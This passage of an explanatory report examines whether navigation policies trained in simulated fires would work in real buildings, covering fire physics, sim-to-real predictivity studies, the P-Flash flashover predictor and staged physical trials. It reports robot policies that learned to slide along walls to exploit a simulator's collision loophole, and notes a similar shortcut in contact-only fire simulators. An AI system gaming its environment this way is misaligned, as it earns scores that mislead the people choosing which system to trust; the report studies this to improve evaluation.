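| 80 cm | 3.4 MW | 1.5 MW |

By this rough estimate, the door must be open a little more than 20 centimetres for the room to stay at flashover. Real houses leak air and windows break, so firefighters should not rely on that number. But it helps explain why limiting the air through the door slowed the fires in UL FSRI's full-scale burns.

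The fully open door also lets in too little air to sustain the 3.8 megawatts in the 76% case, so some of the fuel vapour would leave the room unburnt and catch fire in the hallway. If the agent's route to safety ran through that hallway, a simulator that kept the flames inside the room would send it the wrong way.

Openings also determine where the heat goes. Firefighters use the term "flow path" for the route that air takes to the fire and hot gas takes away from it. If a house has an open door in the basement and another opening upstairs, air enters at the bottom and hot gas rushes up the stairs. Anyone on the stairs is exposed to that gas, even though the flames may be a floor below.

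Madrzykowski's slides include a 1999 townhouse fire on Cherry Road in Washington, D.C., that killed two firefighters. Firefighters were working on the ground floor, above a basement fire, when another crew opened a glass door to the basement from outside. The fire grew rapidly, and hot gas came up the stairs. A policy that scored safety by distance from the flames would have scored the ground floor as fairly safe until the door opened.

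The speed of growth also matters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a growing fire's power as rising with the square of time. Suppose a room reaches flashover at 1.5 megawatts after three minutes, which is plausible for modern furniture. The fire would reach 0.67 megawatts after two minutes, with one minute left before flashover. A simulated fire that grows at a constant rate and flashes over at the same time would reach 0.67 megawatts after only 80 seconds, with 100 seconds left. An agent trained on the simulated fire would learn to expect 40 seconds too many between 0.67 megawatts and flashover.

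### How large the errors are

Combustion solvers handle these effects much better than fixed rules do, but they also make errors. According to NIST's user guide for FDS, the program predicts temperature and gas velocity to within 10 to 20% of measurements when the modeller specifies the heat release rate; the uncertainty is higher when FDS must predict that rate itself.

An engineer checking a building design can choose a fire and predict where its smoke will go. A simulator for training a navigation policy often has to predict how the fire itself changes after the agent opens a door, which is less certain than predicting the smoke from a chosen fire.

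Even a 20% error in temperature can matter a great deal because radiation rises steeply with temperature. A thick layer of smoke at 500 °C radiates about 20 kilowatts per square metre towards the floor, roughly the level at which flashover begins. At 400 °C it radiates about 12, and at 600 °C about 33. If simulated smoke is 100 °C too cool, a room on the edge of flashover could therefore look like one that an equipped firefighter might endure for most of a minute.

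Simulation errors that differ between rooms are worse than uniform ones because they can change which route appears safest. If the simulator sends smoke down the left corridor and the real smoke goes right, the policy learns to prefer the more dangerous route. An average error of 20% across the whole building would not reveal this mistake. A model that overestimates heat by the same factor everywhere still ranks routes correctly by thermal dose, although it incorrectly predicts where heat exceeds fixed safety limits.

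Real fires also vary in ways that a single simulation does not show. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes ten full-scale mattress fires from the 1970s, only two of which showed the potential to flash over the test room. In other tests it cites, strips of newspaper on the floor caught fire at 17 to 25 kilowatts per square metre, and thin plywood at 21 to 33. Designers can use measurements like these to set realistic ranges for fire strength and ignition thresholds, and to justify including fires that stay small.

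### Crews change the fire

In most navigation simulators, the fire affects the agent but not the reverse. In a real building, firefighters constantly change the fire by forcing doors, breaking windows, closing off rooms and spraying water, often without being able to see one another.

Water can change conditions within seconds, so a route that was too hot may soon become passable. A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.6 megajoules as it warms up and turns to steam. Absorbing 1.5 megawatts would therefore take about 35 litres a minute if all the water evaporated. A typical hose delivers several hundred litres a minute, so it can have a large effect even if most of the water runs off.

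But the water also makes steam, about 1.7 cubic metres at boiling point for every litre that evaporates. Steam can scald people, and the cooled smoke can mix downwards into the clearer air near the floor. Visibility may get worse just as the radiant heat drops. In *FireGround*, spraying only slows a fire's growth or shrinks it, so an agent trained there could learn that water helps, but not that it might have to wait after spraying before moving through the room.

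None of the five actions in Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón's study opens a door or uses a hose. The agent could encounter fire unexpectedly but could not make it worse or better. This leaves out some of the most useful advice an assistant could give, such as "close the door behind you" or "wait until the hose crew is ready". Learning when to give that advice requires a simulator in which the fire changes depending on whether the door is open or shut and whether water is used, even when the firefighter takes the same route.

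The assistant would also need to know what other crews are doing. A sudden rise in temperature might mean the fire has reached another sofa, or someone has broken a window on the other side of the house. The crew might need a different route in the first case, but might need to leave the building at once in the second. A thermal camera on one helmet may show the same picture in both cases, so the simulator should include other crews and the radio messages that report their actions, with some messages late or missing.

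## Whether success in simulation predicts success in reality

A policy trained on a flawed simulated fire may still work in a real building. Whether its score in simulation predicts its score in a real fire is a separate question, about testing rather than training. A developer with ten candidate assistants cannot test each one in a burning house, so the developer will probably use simulated scores to choose which one firefighters get.

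### A coefficient for predictivity

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, argue that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by how well its results predict real ones, and less by how realistic it looks. They run several policies in a real space and in a simulated copy of it. Each policy i gets a simulated score sᵢ and a real score rᵢ, and the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them:

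ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

Here s̄ and r̄ are the average scores. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that real scores fall in a straight line as simulated ones rise. Suppose four policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Real building |
|---|---|---|---|
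| A | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| D | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Average | 75% | 45% | 45% |

In Simulator 1, the four policies' success rates differ from their average by 15, 5, −5 and −15 points. In the real building, they differ by 5, 15, −5 and −15. The products add up to 75 + 75 + 25 + 225 = 400, and each set of squares adds up to 500, so the coefficient is 400/500, or 0.8. The average success rate in Simulator 2 matches the real one, but the coefficient is −1 because the policies rank in the reverse order.

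Simulator 1 is much better for choosing a policy, although it ranks A above B. It also overstates every policy's success by 20 to 40 points. The coefficient doesn't reflect this, because adding the same number to every simulated score leaves the coefficient unchanged. A fire chief deciding whether an assistant is good enough to use at all also needs to know its real success rate.

### Robots that learned to slide along walls

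Kadian and colleagues tested nine policies that steer a small wheeled robot to given coordinates. The policies differed in their sensors and training settings, and all had trained in the Habitat simulator. The team set out cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three arrangements, and scanned each one to make a simulated copy. Each policy steered the robot along five routes, three times each, in every arrangement, for a total of 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

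With the simulator settings from a public competition in 2019, the coefficient for success was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which gives less credit for success by a roundabout route, had a coefficient of 0.60. On that score, 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

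Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that hit a wall in the simulator slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. Some policies learned to push into walls and slide round corners, and the simulator measured their progress in straight lines that could cut through the wall. Kadian and colleagues point out that many simulators and game engines allow sliding because it makes control smoother for human players.

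The team then tested the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the coefficient to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for route efficiency, and cut the number of reversed pairs to five.

These improved figures probably overstate how well simulation predicts reality, because the team used the same real runs to choose the best of 22 settings and to report the result. Testing the chosen setting on new policies or rooms would be fairer. The sample of nine policies is also small, so even without any tuning, a coefficient of 0.84 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

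The most predictive simulator moved its robot with perfect precision, which is odd because real robots don't move that way. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of movement error was wrong. But the same model seems to have helped in training, because for all three types of sensor, policies trained with the full amount of error took more efficient routes on the real robot than those trained with half. The best simulator for training a policy may therefore not be the best one for testing it.

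A fire simulator that burns agents only on contact has a similar loophole, because agents can take shortcuts right beside the flames without penalty. Kadian and colleagues could close their loophole by changing one setting, but a fire simulator would need a model of heat. They also had 405 real runs to compare with their simulated ones. If each run needed its own live burn, 405 runs would take nearly seven months at two burns a day.

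### Equal success rates, different failures

A simulator can also predict the average success rate well but individual runs poorly. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, sent a robot to find objects such as a sofa or a toilet in six real homes it had never seen. They compared three kinds of system, each over 60 episodes. The end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn camera data into movements. The modular system builds a map with labelled objects, uses a learned component to choose where to look next, and plans a path there with conventional methods. The classical system builds the same map but always heads for the nearest unexplored area.

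All three systems succeeded in about 80% of simulated episodes, so their simulated scores were almost no use for predicting how much they would differ in the real homes. There, the modular system's success rate rose from 81% to 90% and the classical system's from 78% to 80%, but the end-to-end system's fell from 77% to 23%.

To see why, the team scanned one of the homes and ran the same ten episodes in the real home and in its copy. They included four versions of the end-to-end system:

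| Policy | Simulated copy | Real home | Reported coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end 1, trained with the simulator's usual camera settings | 80% | 0% | 0.20 |
| End-to-end 2, trained with the real robot's camera settings | 70% | 0% | 0.30 |
| End-to-end 3, as 2, but with object recognition trained on real images | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| End-to-end 4, as 3, but trained only by imitation | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
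| Modular | 80% | 90% | 0.70 |
| Classical | 80% | 90% | 0.70 |

Among the four end-to-end versions, every change that lowered the simulated score either raised the real score or left it unchanged. A developer who chose the version with the highest simulated score would have picked one that never succeeded in the real home. Kadian and colleagues' coefficient for the correlation between simulated and real performance is −0.91 across these versions, although ten episodes per version is a small sample.

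The coefficients in the table instead measure how well a single policy's simulated outcome matches its real one in each episode. Gervet and colleagues also call this a Pearson correlation, but it cannot be one for the policies in the first two rows, because they failed every real episode and a correlation is undefined when one set of outcomes never varies. For five of the six policies, the reported figure fits the share of episodes that ended the same way in simulation and in reality.

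If the modular system's 0.70 is such a share, its success rates allow only one breakdown of the ten episodes. Seven succeeded in both settings, two failed only in simulation, and one failed only in reality, so no failure in simulation predicted a real one. If outcomes in the two settings were unrelated, they would match 74% of the time on average at these success rates (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so 70% is no better than chance.

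Gervet and colleagues also found that the causes of failure differed between simulation and reality. Five of the modular system's six real failures across all the homes came from errors in the depth sensor, for example when it faced a mirror or a television. In simulation, the depth readings were perfect, and most failures came from flaws in the scans, which made objects hard to recognise or doorways too narrow. A developer who used the simulated failures to improve the system would have worked mainly on problems that real homes don't have.

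For a firefighter's assistant, where it fails could matter more than its average success rate. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 90% of routes both in simulation and in reality, but fails in long corridors in simulation and on smoky stairs in reality. A fire department that relied on the simulation would keep the assistant out of long corridors and trust it on smoky stairs.

### When simulated training beats real training

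Training in simulation can still work better than training on real data. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of policy on simulated or real data and tested each version on a wheeled robot in places such as offices, an apartment and a fallout shelter. The robot had to follow a route using images recorded along it beforehand.

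| Training data | Samples | Success in 63 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.2 million | 44% |
| Simulated | 1.2 million | 22% |
| Simulated | 12 million | 75% |

With equal amounts of data, the version trained on real data succeeded twice as often as the version trained in simulation. The simulation-trained version beat it by 31 points only after training on ten times as much data. Suomela and colleagues accept that 12 million real samples might have closed the gap, but collecting them would take enormous work, while simulated samples take almost none to generate.

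They think the main reason is that a simulated robot can learn from its own mistakes. Existing recordings of real robots show only what their drivers did, so a policy that copies them has little guidance once it drifts off course. In simulation, the learner sometimes chose its own actions, while an expert program with full access to the simulator worked out what the learner should have done from wherever it ended up.

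The team tested this by training another version on 12 million simulated samples from the expert alone. It succeeded on 87% of simulated routes, against 91% for the version that had practised on its own mistakes. On the real robot, their success rates were 23% and 80%. The gap grew from four points to 57, probably because a real robot makes more small errors and has to recover from them more often.

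The other reason is the part of the network that processes images. Suomela and colleagues used one already trained using several large vision models, and kept it fixed while training the rest of the network. When they replaced it with one trained only to classify photographs, the success rate fell to 79% in simulation and 13% in reality.

Across the five versions in that test, the coefficient is high, at 0.85, but two versions that tied at 87% in simulation reached 23% and 40% in reality. The simulated and real routes also differed, so this comparison is looser than one that uses a scanned copy of the same room.

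### The same lessons in smoke and heat

All of these robots drove through clear air. The advantage of practising on mistakes should carry over to fires best, because it doesn't depend on what the camera sees. In a simulated fire, the expert program could have data on the heat and gas in every room and compute the safest way back from any wrong turn. Its advice would only be as good as the simulated fire, though, and some mistakes leave no way back. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) describes a robot in a physical maze that drove into a dead end, turned back, drove into the same one again, and never reached its goal. A firefighter following such a route would also use up air.

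The success of modular systems is harder to carry over to real fires. The component that chooses where to go uses a map instead of images, so it isn't exposed to the differences between simulated and real images. But building the map requires distance measurements. The depth sensor was already the main weakness in clear air, and many sensors of that kind don't work in smoke. A map built from radar might keep the advantage of not relying on images, but the policy would have to cope with sparse data and false reflections.

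Image networks trained on ordinary photographs may help robots navigate in poor light. Suomela and colleagues' robot kept working when the light changed between dim and normal after the route was recorded. Dense smoke is a different problem because it removes the contrast these networks need.

How well simulation predicts real performance may also depend on the building. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, tested one agent in a furnished French castle and a modern office. In the castle, it succeeded in 73% of simulated episodes and 100% of real ones. In the office, it succeeded in 100% of simulated episodes and 50% of real ones. These percentages are rough, since there were only 10 or 11 episodes per building. But someone who checked the simulator only in the castle would have concluded that it underestimates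 real performance.

Sadek and colleagues also gave the agent extra training on a scan of each building. Its real success rate in the office rose from 50% to 100%, but in the castle it failed one of 11 real episodes, where it had failed none before. *ReaDy-Go* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using video of the target site to build a photorealistic simulator with moving people. A fire department could do this for a hospital or a factory in its district, but it would rarely have a scan of the house that is burning. Even if it did, smoke and soot would soon make the rooms look different from the scan.

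### A flashover predictor in thirteen house fires

The nearest precedent from fire research is P-Flash, a NIST program trained on simulated fires and then tested on measurements from real ones. It uses temperatures from heat detectors in several rooms to predict whether a flashover will happen within the next 30 or 60 seconds, but it doesn't choose routes. The detectors stop working when they get too hot, so it often has to infer conditions in the burning room from temperatures in adjacent rooms.

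*Predicting Flashover Occurrence Using Surrogate Temperature Data* (Fu, Tam and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of P-Flash trained and tested on 5,041 simulated fires in a single-storey, three-bedroom house. The fires came from CFAST, NIST's zone model, with different burning items and different doors and windows open. The 30-second version was right 82% of the time on simulated fires held out of its training, and about 75% of the time on temperatures from 13 full-scale burns in a real house with the same layout.

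A drop of seven points looks modest, but the average hides a serious failure:

| Where the fire started | Correct 15 seconds before flashover | Correct 30 seconds before flashover | Correct when no flashover was near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bedroom | 25% | 0% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues estimate that a firefighter takes ten seconds to crawl three metres, so a 30-second warning gives them time to crawl about nine metres. The program never gave that much warning in the four bedroom fires. Most of its mistakes in simulation were false alarms, according to NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger*, but all of its mistakes in the real bedrooms were missed flashovers.

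The researchers attribute the failure to the simulated furniture's heat release rates, which they had taken from experiments in open laboratories, where heat escapes. In a small bedroom, the hot surroundings heat the mattress and make it burn faster. Temperatures in the real burns rose nearly twice as fast as in the training data.

Before training, they had checked the simulator, CFAST, against two burns in a full-scale house of the same design, and its temperatures were within about 10 to 30 °C of the measurements. But those burns used gas burners, whose power the experimenters controlled, so the check did not test whether the simulator had the right power for a burning mattress. CFAST calculated the effects of a known fire well, but the mattress fire in its input was inaccurate. A navigation policy trained on the same data might have overestimated how much time it had to cross a bedroom.

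Tam, Fu and colleagues, in *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*, a 2023 paper, expanded the training data to more than 110,000 simulated fires, including more that grew quickly. The new program, P-Flashv2, did better on the same 13 burns:

| Warning period | Accuracy in simulation | Accuracy in real burns |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| 60 seconds | 89.5% | 85.6% |

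The 30-second version recognised every real flashover at both 15 and 30 seconds, including those in bedrooms. This time the weakness was false alarms. In two of the kitchen fires, which never reached flashover, the 60-second version wrongly predicted it at 10 of the 16 moments tested. These two fires had started in raised cabinets in a closed house, while all the simulated fires had started on the floor. The two fires peaked and then died down, but the program could not detect the cooling because the nearby heat detectors had already failed.

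P-Flashv2 never trained on the real burns, but those burns are no longer a fresh test because they had already revealed the first version's weakness. The program also works only for this house layout and needs retraining for any other. Still, P-Flash is encouraging for people who train systems on simulated fires, because more and better simulations clearly improved its results in real ones. The real burns were needed to find out what the simulations lacked.

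In the 2023 paper, Tam and colleagues also report simulated and real accuracy for nine versions of the network, so Kadian and colleagues' coefficient can be calculated for real fires. It is 0.88 for 30-second warnings and 0.51 for 60-second ones, and in both cases the version that scored best in simulation also scored best in real fires. But the 30-second figure depends on only 52 moments from the 13 burns, and the best version got about four more of them right than the worst. The network also made its predictions from recorded temperatures, so one mistake could not lead to another as it can in navigation.

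### The missing test

Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no navigation policy trained in a simulated fire and then tested in a physical one. The searches did not cover news, the wider web or the medical database PubMed, and they would miss unpublished work by companies or armed forces. The results are good evidence that such tests are rare, but they don't prove that nobody has done one.

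The closest match is a smoke-following drone. Pal, Sharma and colleagues trained its controller by reinforcement learning in Unreal Engine and flew it through artificial smoke over an open field (*Autonomous Drone for Dynamic Smoke Plume Tracking*, 2025). An image-recognition network, trained on both simulated and real smoke, reduces each camera image to a black-and-white outline of the smoke, which the controller receives instead of the image. The outlines look much the same in simulation and reality, as do the maps in Gervet and colleagues' modular system.

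The learned controller kept the drone inside the real smoke 73% of the time, so its training transferred, but it is unclear whether its advantage over a conventional controller did. In the two hardest simulated winds, the learned controller spent about 16 percentage points more time in the smoke than the conventional one. In the field, its lead was 1.5 points (72.7% against 71.2%), and it flew further from the centre of the plume on average. Pal and colleagues regard the field tests as confirming the simulation, but note that they could not give both controllers the same smoke. The results are therefore too weak to show which controller is better outdoors.

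Each of the nearest examples lacks something that a test of navigation in a structure fire would need:

| System | Learned in simulated fire or smoke? | Physical test | Chose its own movements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón's game-engine agent | Yes | None | Yes |
| Wagner and colleagues' heat-avoiding network | Yes | None | Yes |
| P-Flash | Yes | 13 house burns | No |
| Pal and colleagues' drone | Yes | Artificial smoke outdoors, with no fire or building | Yes, to stay in the smoke |
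| Spot robot beside a propane burner | No, it used a formula for radiant heat | One steady fire | Yes |

The main obstacle is probably not a lack of suitable machines. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) lists tracked robots designed to find people in smoky apartments and drones that enter buildings through open windows.

Tests are harder to repeat with real fires. Kadian and colleagues could put their cardboard boxes back in the same places, but Fu and colleagues note that fires grew quite differently even when the experimenters repeated the same set-up. If identical set-ups can produce different fires, even a perfect simulator could not predict every run. Some of the mismatch between a simulated run and a real one would come from this variation, and one burn is not enough to measure how much.

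## How to measure the gap with physical trials

Physical trials are needed to catch errors that nobody thought to simulate. Firefighters wear a PASS (personal alert safety system), which sounds a loud alarm if the wearer stops moving. According to a US Fire Administration notice (Dickinson, 2006), investigations of firefighter deaths found that high temperatures can make the alarm too quiet to pick out from the noise of the fire scene, even though the devices involved had all met the certification standard. EHS Today reports that the alarm was barely audible or went unheard in four deaths between 2001 and 2004. Before those investigations, a designer simulating a rescue would have had no reason to model this fault.

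Heat can also make radios fail, which matters for an assistant that sends its advice by radio. When NIST heated handheld radios to 100 °C for 25 minutes, they all held their frequency. NIST reports that at 160 °C, four stopped transmitting and the signals of three others drifted badly. Three radios did not recover after cooling.

But physical tests can miss these faults too. The alarms had presumably passed physical tests to earn their certificates, and every radio would have passed a trial at 100 °C. A trial exposes only the failures that its conditions cause, so anyone who demands physical trials also has to specify how hot and smoky they should be and how many to run.

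### From clear air to a live burn

Developers can learn more by running a policy through a series of trials that add difficulties in stages than by taking it straight to a live burn. If it failed in the live burn, nobody would know whether the smoke, the heat, the radio or the firefighter was the cause. Each stage has its own simulated copy with the same difficulties and no others, so each set of paired trials checks one part of the simulator.

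| Trial | What it adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned building in clear air | Real movement, sensors and radio delays, and a person who has to follow the advice | Smoke and heat |
| Artificial fog | Loss of visible light | Heat and soot |
| Hot smoke piped from a fire | Soot, and hot gas in front of the thermal camera | Nearby flames and a route long enough to navigate |
| Gas-fired trainer | Flames and radiant heat under an operator's control | Burning furniture and realistic toxic gas |
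| Live burn in a furnished building | A fire that grows and responds to doors and water | People who don't know the building |

Clear-air trials are easy enough to repeat hundreds of times, as Kadian and colleagues did. The simulated copy is also getting easier to make. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned a robot's workspace with a phone and imported the scan into their simulator, although a whole house would take more work. To test a navigation assistant without smoke, researchers can give blacked-out masks to volunteers who have never seen the building, so that they have to depend on the assistant's advice.

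The fog trials repeat the same routes with a smoke generator running. Testers should measure the extinction coefficient along each route so that the simulated copy contains the same amount of smoke. Ladstaedter and colleagues concluded that cold smoke cannot reproduce a real fire, so good results in fog are evidence about the colour camera, lidar and radar but not the thermal camera.

Equipment for the hot-smoke stage already exists. *Use of Preliminary Exposure Reduction Practices or Laundering to Mitigate Polycyclic Aromatic Hydrocarbon Contamination*, a study of dirty firefighting gear, describes a 12-metre shipping container with a burning sofa in the middle section and ducts that carry the smoke into a chamber at each end. The researchers exposed mannequins in full gear to the smoke for ten minutes at a time, and repeated this 40 times with identical sofas. Cameras and radios could take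 the mannequins' place. Each chamber is only 4.6 metres long, so this stage can test the sensors and the software that interprets their data, but not a whole route. If the policy can find a door in fog but not in hot smoke, the thermal camera is the first thing to check.

A gas-fired trainer is a mock-up of a room with burners that an operator can turn down or shut off. KFT's *Realistic Fire*, a manufacturer's page, gives temperatures of 590 °C at the ceiling and 260 °C at a height of 1.5 metres. The Spot robot's walks around a propane burner were a small outdoor version of this stage. The gas flow determines the fire's power, so a mismatch in heat between the real and simulated runs must have another source, such as the radiation model. KFT also says the radiant heat is identical to that of ordinary solid-fuel fires, but testers should check this by measuring it, because sooty fires radiate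 more of their power than clean ones.

A firefighting trainer is a poor place to test an assistant's advice about toxic gas. The US Navy's *Stack gas measurement of burning propane for an experimental fire fighting trainer* found that operators could keep the emissions, including carbon monoxide, within safe limits. This protects trainees, but it also means that an assistant that ignored carbon monoxide would pass the test.

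Fuel choice also matters in live burns. Fire academies usually burn wooden pallets and straw, and Regan (2018), in *Report on Study of the Fire Service Training Environment*, warns that these behave differently from synthetic furnishings. FSRI's *Study of the Fire Service Training Environment* lists false lessons students may learn from such fires, including "ventilation always leads to cooling". A policy that had learned the same false rule could do well in a pallet fire by telling people to open doors.

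*Electrocardiographic Responses Following Live-Fire Firefighting Drills* describes a better setting, a purpose-built, 111-square-metre house where crews fought fires in two fully furnished bedrooms. The researchers bought the same make of every piece of furniture for each repeat.

Wall material also affects how hot a trial gets. FSRI's *New Report on Study of the Fire Service Training Environment* (2018) describes 37 burns in L-shaped training rooms. Rooms lined with plasterboard got hotter than steel ones, although the steel rooms were briefly worse for firefighters just after they began spraying water. A policy that passes in a steel container has therefore been tested in milder heat, for most of the fire, than it would be in an ordinary house with the same furniture.

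FSRI judged its repeated burns similar enough for its purposes. This is more encouraging than the result from Fu and colleagues, whose identical set-ups produced quite different fires. But fires similar enough for comparing wall linings can still reach flashover a minute apart, and that difference could determine whether a route is safe.

Adding difficulties in stages can miss failures that occur only when several are present at once, such as when smoke is both dense and very hot. Only the live burn combines them all, so it is still necessary even after good results at every earlier stage.

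### Replaying recorded fires

Testers can also learn from live burns without anybody following the policy's advice. A crew carries the sensors through a training fire, either without the assistant or ignoring it. Afterwards, the developer runs the policy on the recordings and compares its advice with the heat and gas that instruments measured in each room. If the policy recommends a doorway where the heat flux was 20 kilowatts per square metre, the developer has found a dangerous mistake without anyone being hurt by it.

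Fire academies already hold regular burns, so recording them would cost little extra, and each recording can be replayed to test every later version of the policy. P-Flash's results in 13 house fires came from this kind of replay. Replay shows how a policy processes real heat and sensor faults, and how long its software takes to respond.

Replaying recordings cannot show what would have happened if someone had followed the policy's advice. Suppose a route has 20 decisions, and the advice has an independent 95% chance of matching the crew's choice at each one. The chance that all 20 match is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On the other 64% of routes, the crew's route differs from the advised one at some point, and the rest of the recording may show places the advised route would never have reached. Developers can score each piece of advice but cannot calculate a success rate or tell whether one mistake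 would have led to another.

Heat and gas sensors in every room help a little, because their readings can be used to estimate exposure along the advised route. The estimate fails if the policy advised opening a door that the crew left shut, because opening it would have changed the fire. Recordings also cover few of the worst places, because trained crews avoid them.

The recordings need to come from fires hot enough to affect the policy's sensors. *MmodalFire*, a fire-detection dataset of video and sensor recordings, includes burning wood, cotton rope, polyurethane foam and heptane. The temperature barely changed during the wood and rope fires, so a policy could handle those recordings perfectly and still fail when hot gas blinds its sensors.

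### What to record

Testers should define success before the first trial. For a navigation assistant, success might mean that the firefighter reaches the target within a time limit and stays below a heat limit. If testers set these limits after seeing the results, they can count a narrow failure as a success.

Physical trials need to measure both peak heat flux and thermal dose, since the same dose does more harm when it arrives quickly. The sensors should be on the person or robot and face several directions, because instruments on the walls only roughly measure the heat a moving person receives.

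Testers should count wrong advice separately, because a firefighter who ignores it may still succeed. They could count an instruction as wrong if following it would have led to a blocked route or to heat above the limit. If an instructor stops a firefighter from following a dangerous instruction, the trial should count as failed, because the heat sensors won't record the injury that the instructor prevented.

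The error rate per trip matters more than the error rate per instruction. If 1% of instructions are wrong and a trip has 20 of them, about 18% of trips will include at least one wrong instruction.

The delay runs from the moment a sensor detects a change to the moment the firefighter acts. Testers should time the software, the radio link and the person separately, since a faster computer won't help someone who can't hear the instruction. When NIST tested wireless PASS alarms, strong radio interference sometimes delayed the signal by more than a minute, which the researchers counted as a failure. At the crawling speed that Fu and colleagues assume, a firefighter would cover 18 metres in a minute.

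Finally, someone has to log when each door was open, where the fire started, and how temperature and smoke changed in each room, because nobody can build a simulated copy of the trial without this information.

### Correcting the simulated score

Simulated runs are plentiful but biased, and real trials are reliable but scarce. Prediction-powered inference combines them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this statistical method to robots. They start from the average score in many simulated runs, then correct it with the average difference between real and simulated scores in a smaller number of paired trials:

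estimate = S̄ + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

S̄ is the average score over the large set of simulated runs, n is the number of pairs, and rᵢ and sᵢ are the real and simulated scores in pair i. If the simulated scores are always 20 points too high, every difference rᵢ − sᵢ is −20 points and the correction removes the error completely. The simulator can therefore be inaccurate, as long as its error is consistent.

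An approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(V_d / n + V_s / N)

where V_d is the variance of the differences, V_s is the variance of the simulated scores and N is the number of simulated runs in the large set. With thousands of simulated runs, the second term almost disappears. The method then beats real trials alone only if V_d is smaller than the variance of the real scores.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with two policies for a robot arm that picks up objects. One had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The other was a general-purpose robot model called π₀. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a computer model of each from a single photograph. They used 60 of these pairs at a time, along with up to 2,100 extra simulated objects from an online library.

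| Policy and task | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, varied objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π₀, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judging by the variances, the team could have saved nearly half the trials instead of a quarter. The saving was probably smaller because the team's interval method guarantees its coverage even for small samples.

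In the case where simulation saved no real trials, π₀ had an average real score of 0.98, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. An assistant good enough for firefighters should also rarely fail, so simulation may save the fewest real trials for the policies developers most want to certify.

The correction also assumes that the paired trials and the extra simulated runs come from the same mix of situations. In the test with four starting positions, π₀ averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra library objects. Its real average was 0.825, but the formula gives about 0.78. Chance could explain the difference, but the library objects could also be harder, in which case more simulated runs would not remove the error.

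Modellers could easily bias the estimate by feeding each live burn's measured heat release rate into its simulated copy. The pairs would agree better, but the other simulated fires have no measured rate to use. The correction from the pairs would then be too small for those fires, and the estimate could be too high.

Xu and colleagues checked the method against a much larger set of real trials. They ran each of two robot-arm policies 300 times on a real grasping task to establish a reference success rate, then tried to recover it from 1,000 simulated runs and 20 pairs, three times over:

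| Policy | 20 real trials alone | Corrected simulation | Reference from 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π₀ | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The corrected estimate was closer to the reference in all six comparisons, but three attempts per policy are too few to measure the improvement precisely. A table-top grasp is also far easier to simulate than a fire.

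### A worked estimate for a firefighter's assistant

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 83% of 1,000 simulated trips. The developer also runs 30 paired trials, in which the assistant succeeds 25 times in simulation and 18 times in reality:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 17 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 4 |

The real and simulated outcomes differ in nine pairs. The average difference is (18 − 25)/30, or about −23 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 83 − 23 = 60%.

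The difference is −1 in eight pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the rest. The variance of the differences is 9/30 − (7/30)², or about 0.246. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.246/30 + 0.141/1,000), or about 18 points. The 30 real trials alone, with 18 successes (60%), also give a margin of about 18 points. Adding the simulation therefore didn't noticeably narrow the margin, and running a million simulated trips instead of a thousand would narrow it by less than half a point.

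If the assistant succeeds in 24 of the 30 real trials and only one pair disagrees, the estimate is about 80%, with a margin of about 7 points. The 30 real trials alone would give a margin of 14 points, and it would take about 130 of them to reach 7. The smaller margin depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trips. A simulator can rank policies well, with a high correlation coefficient across them, and still predict individual trips poorly.

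These margins are rough because they rely on a normal approximation, which works badly when the result depends on a few events. With two disagreements in the same direction instead of one, the margin would be about 9 points. With no disagreements, the formula gives about 2 points, which is too small because 30 matching pairs aren't enough to show that the simulator is almost perfect.

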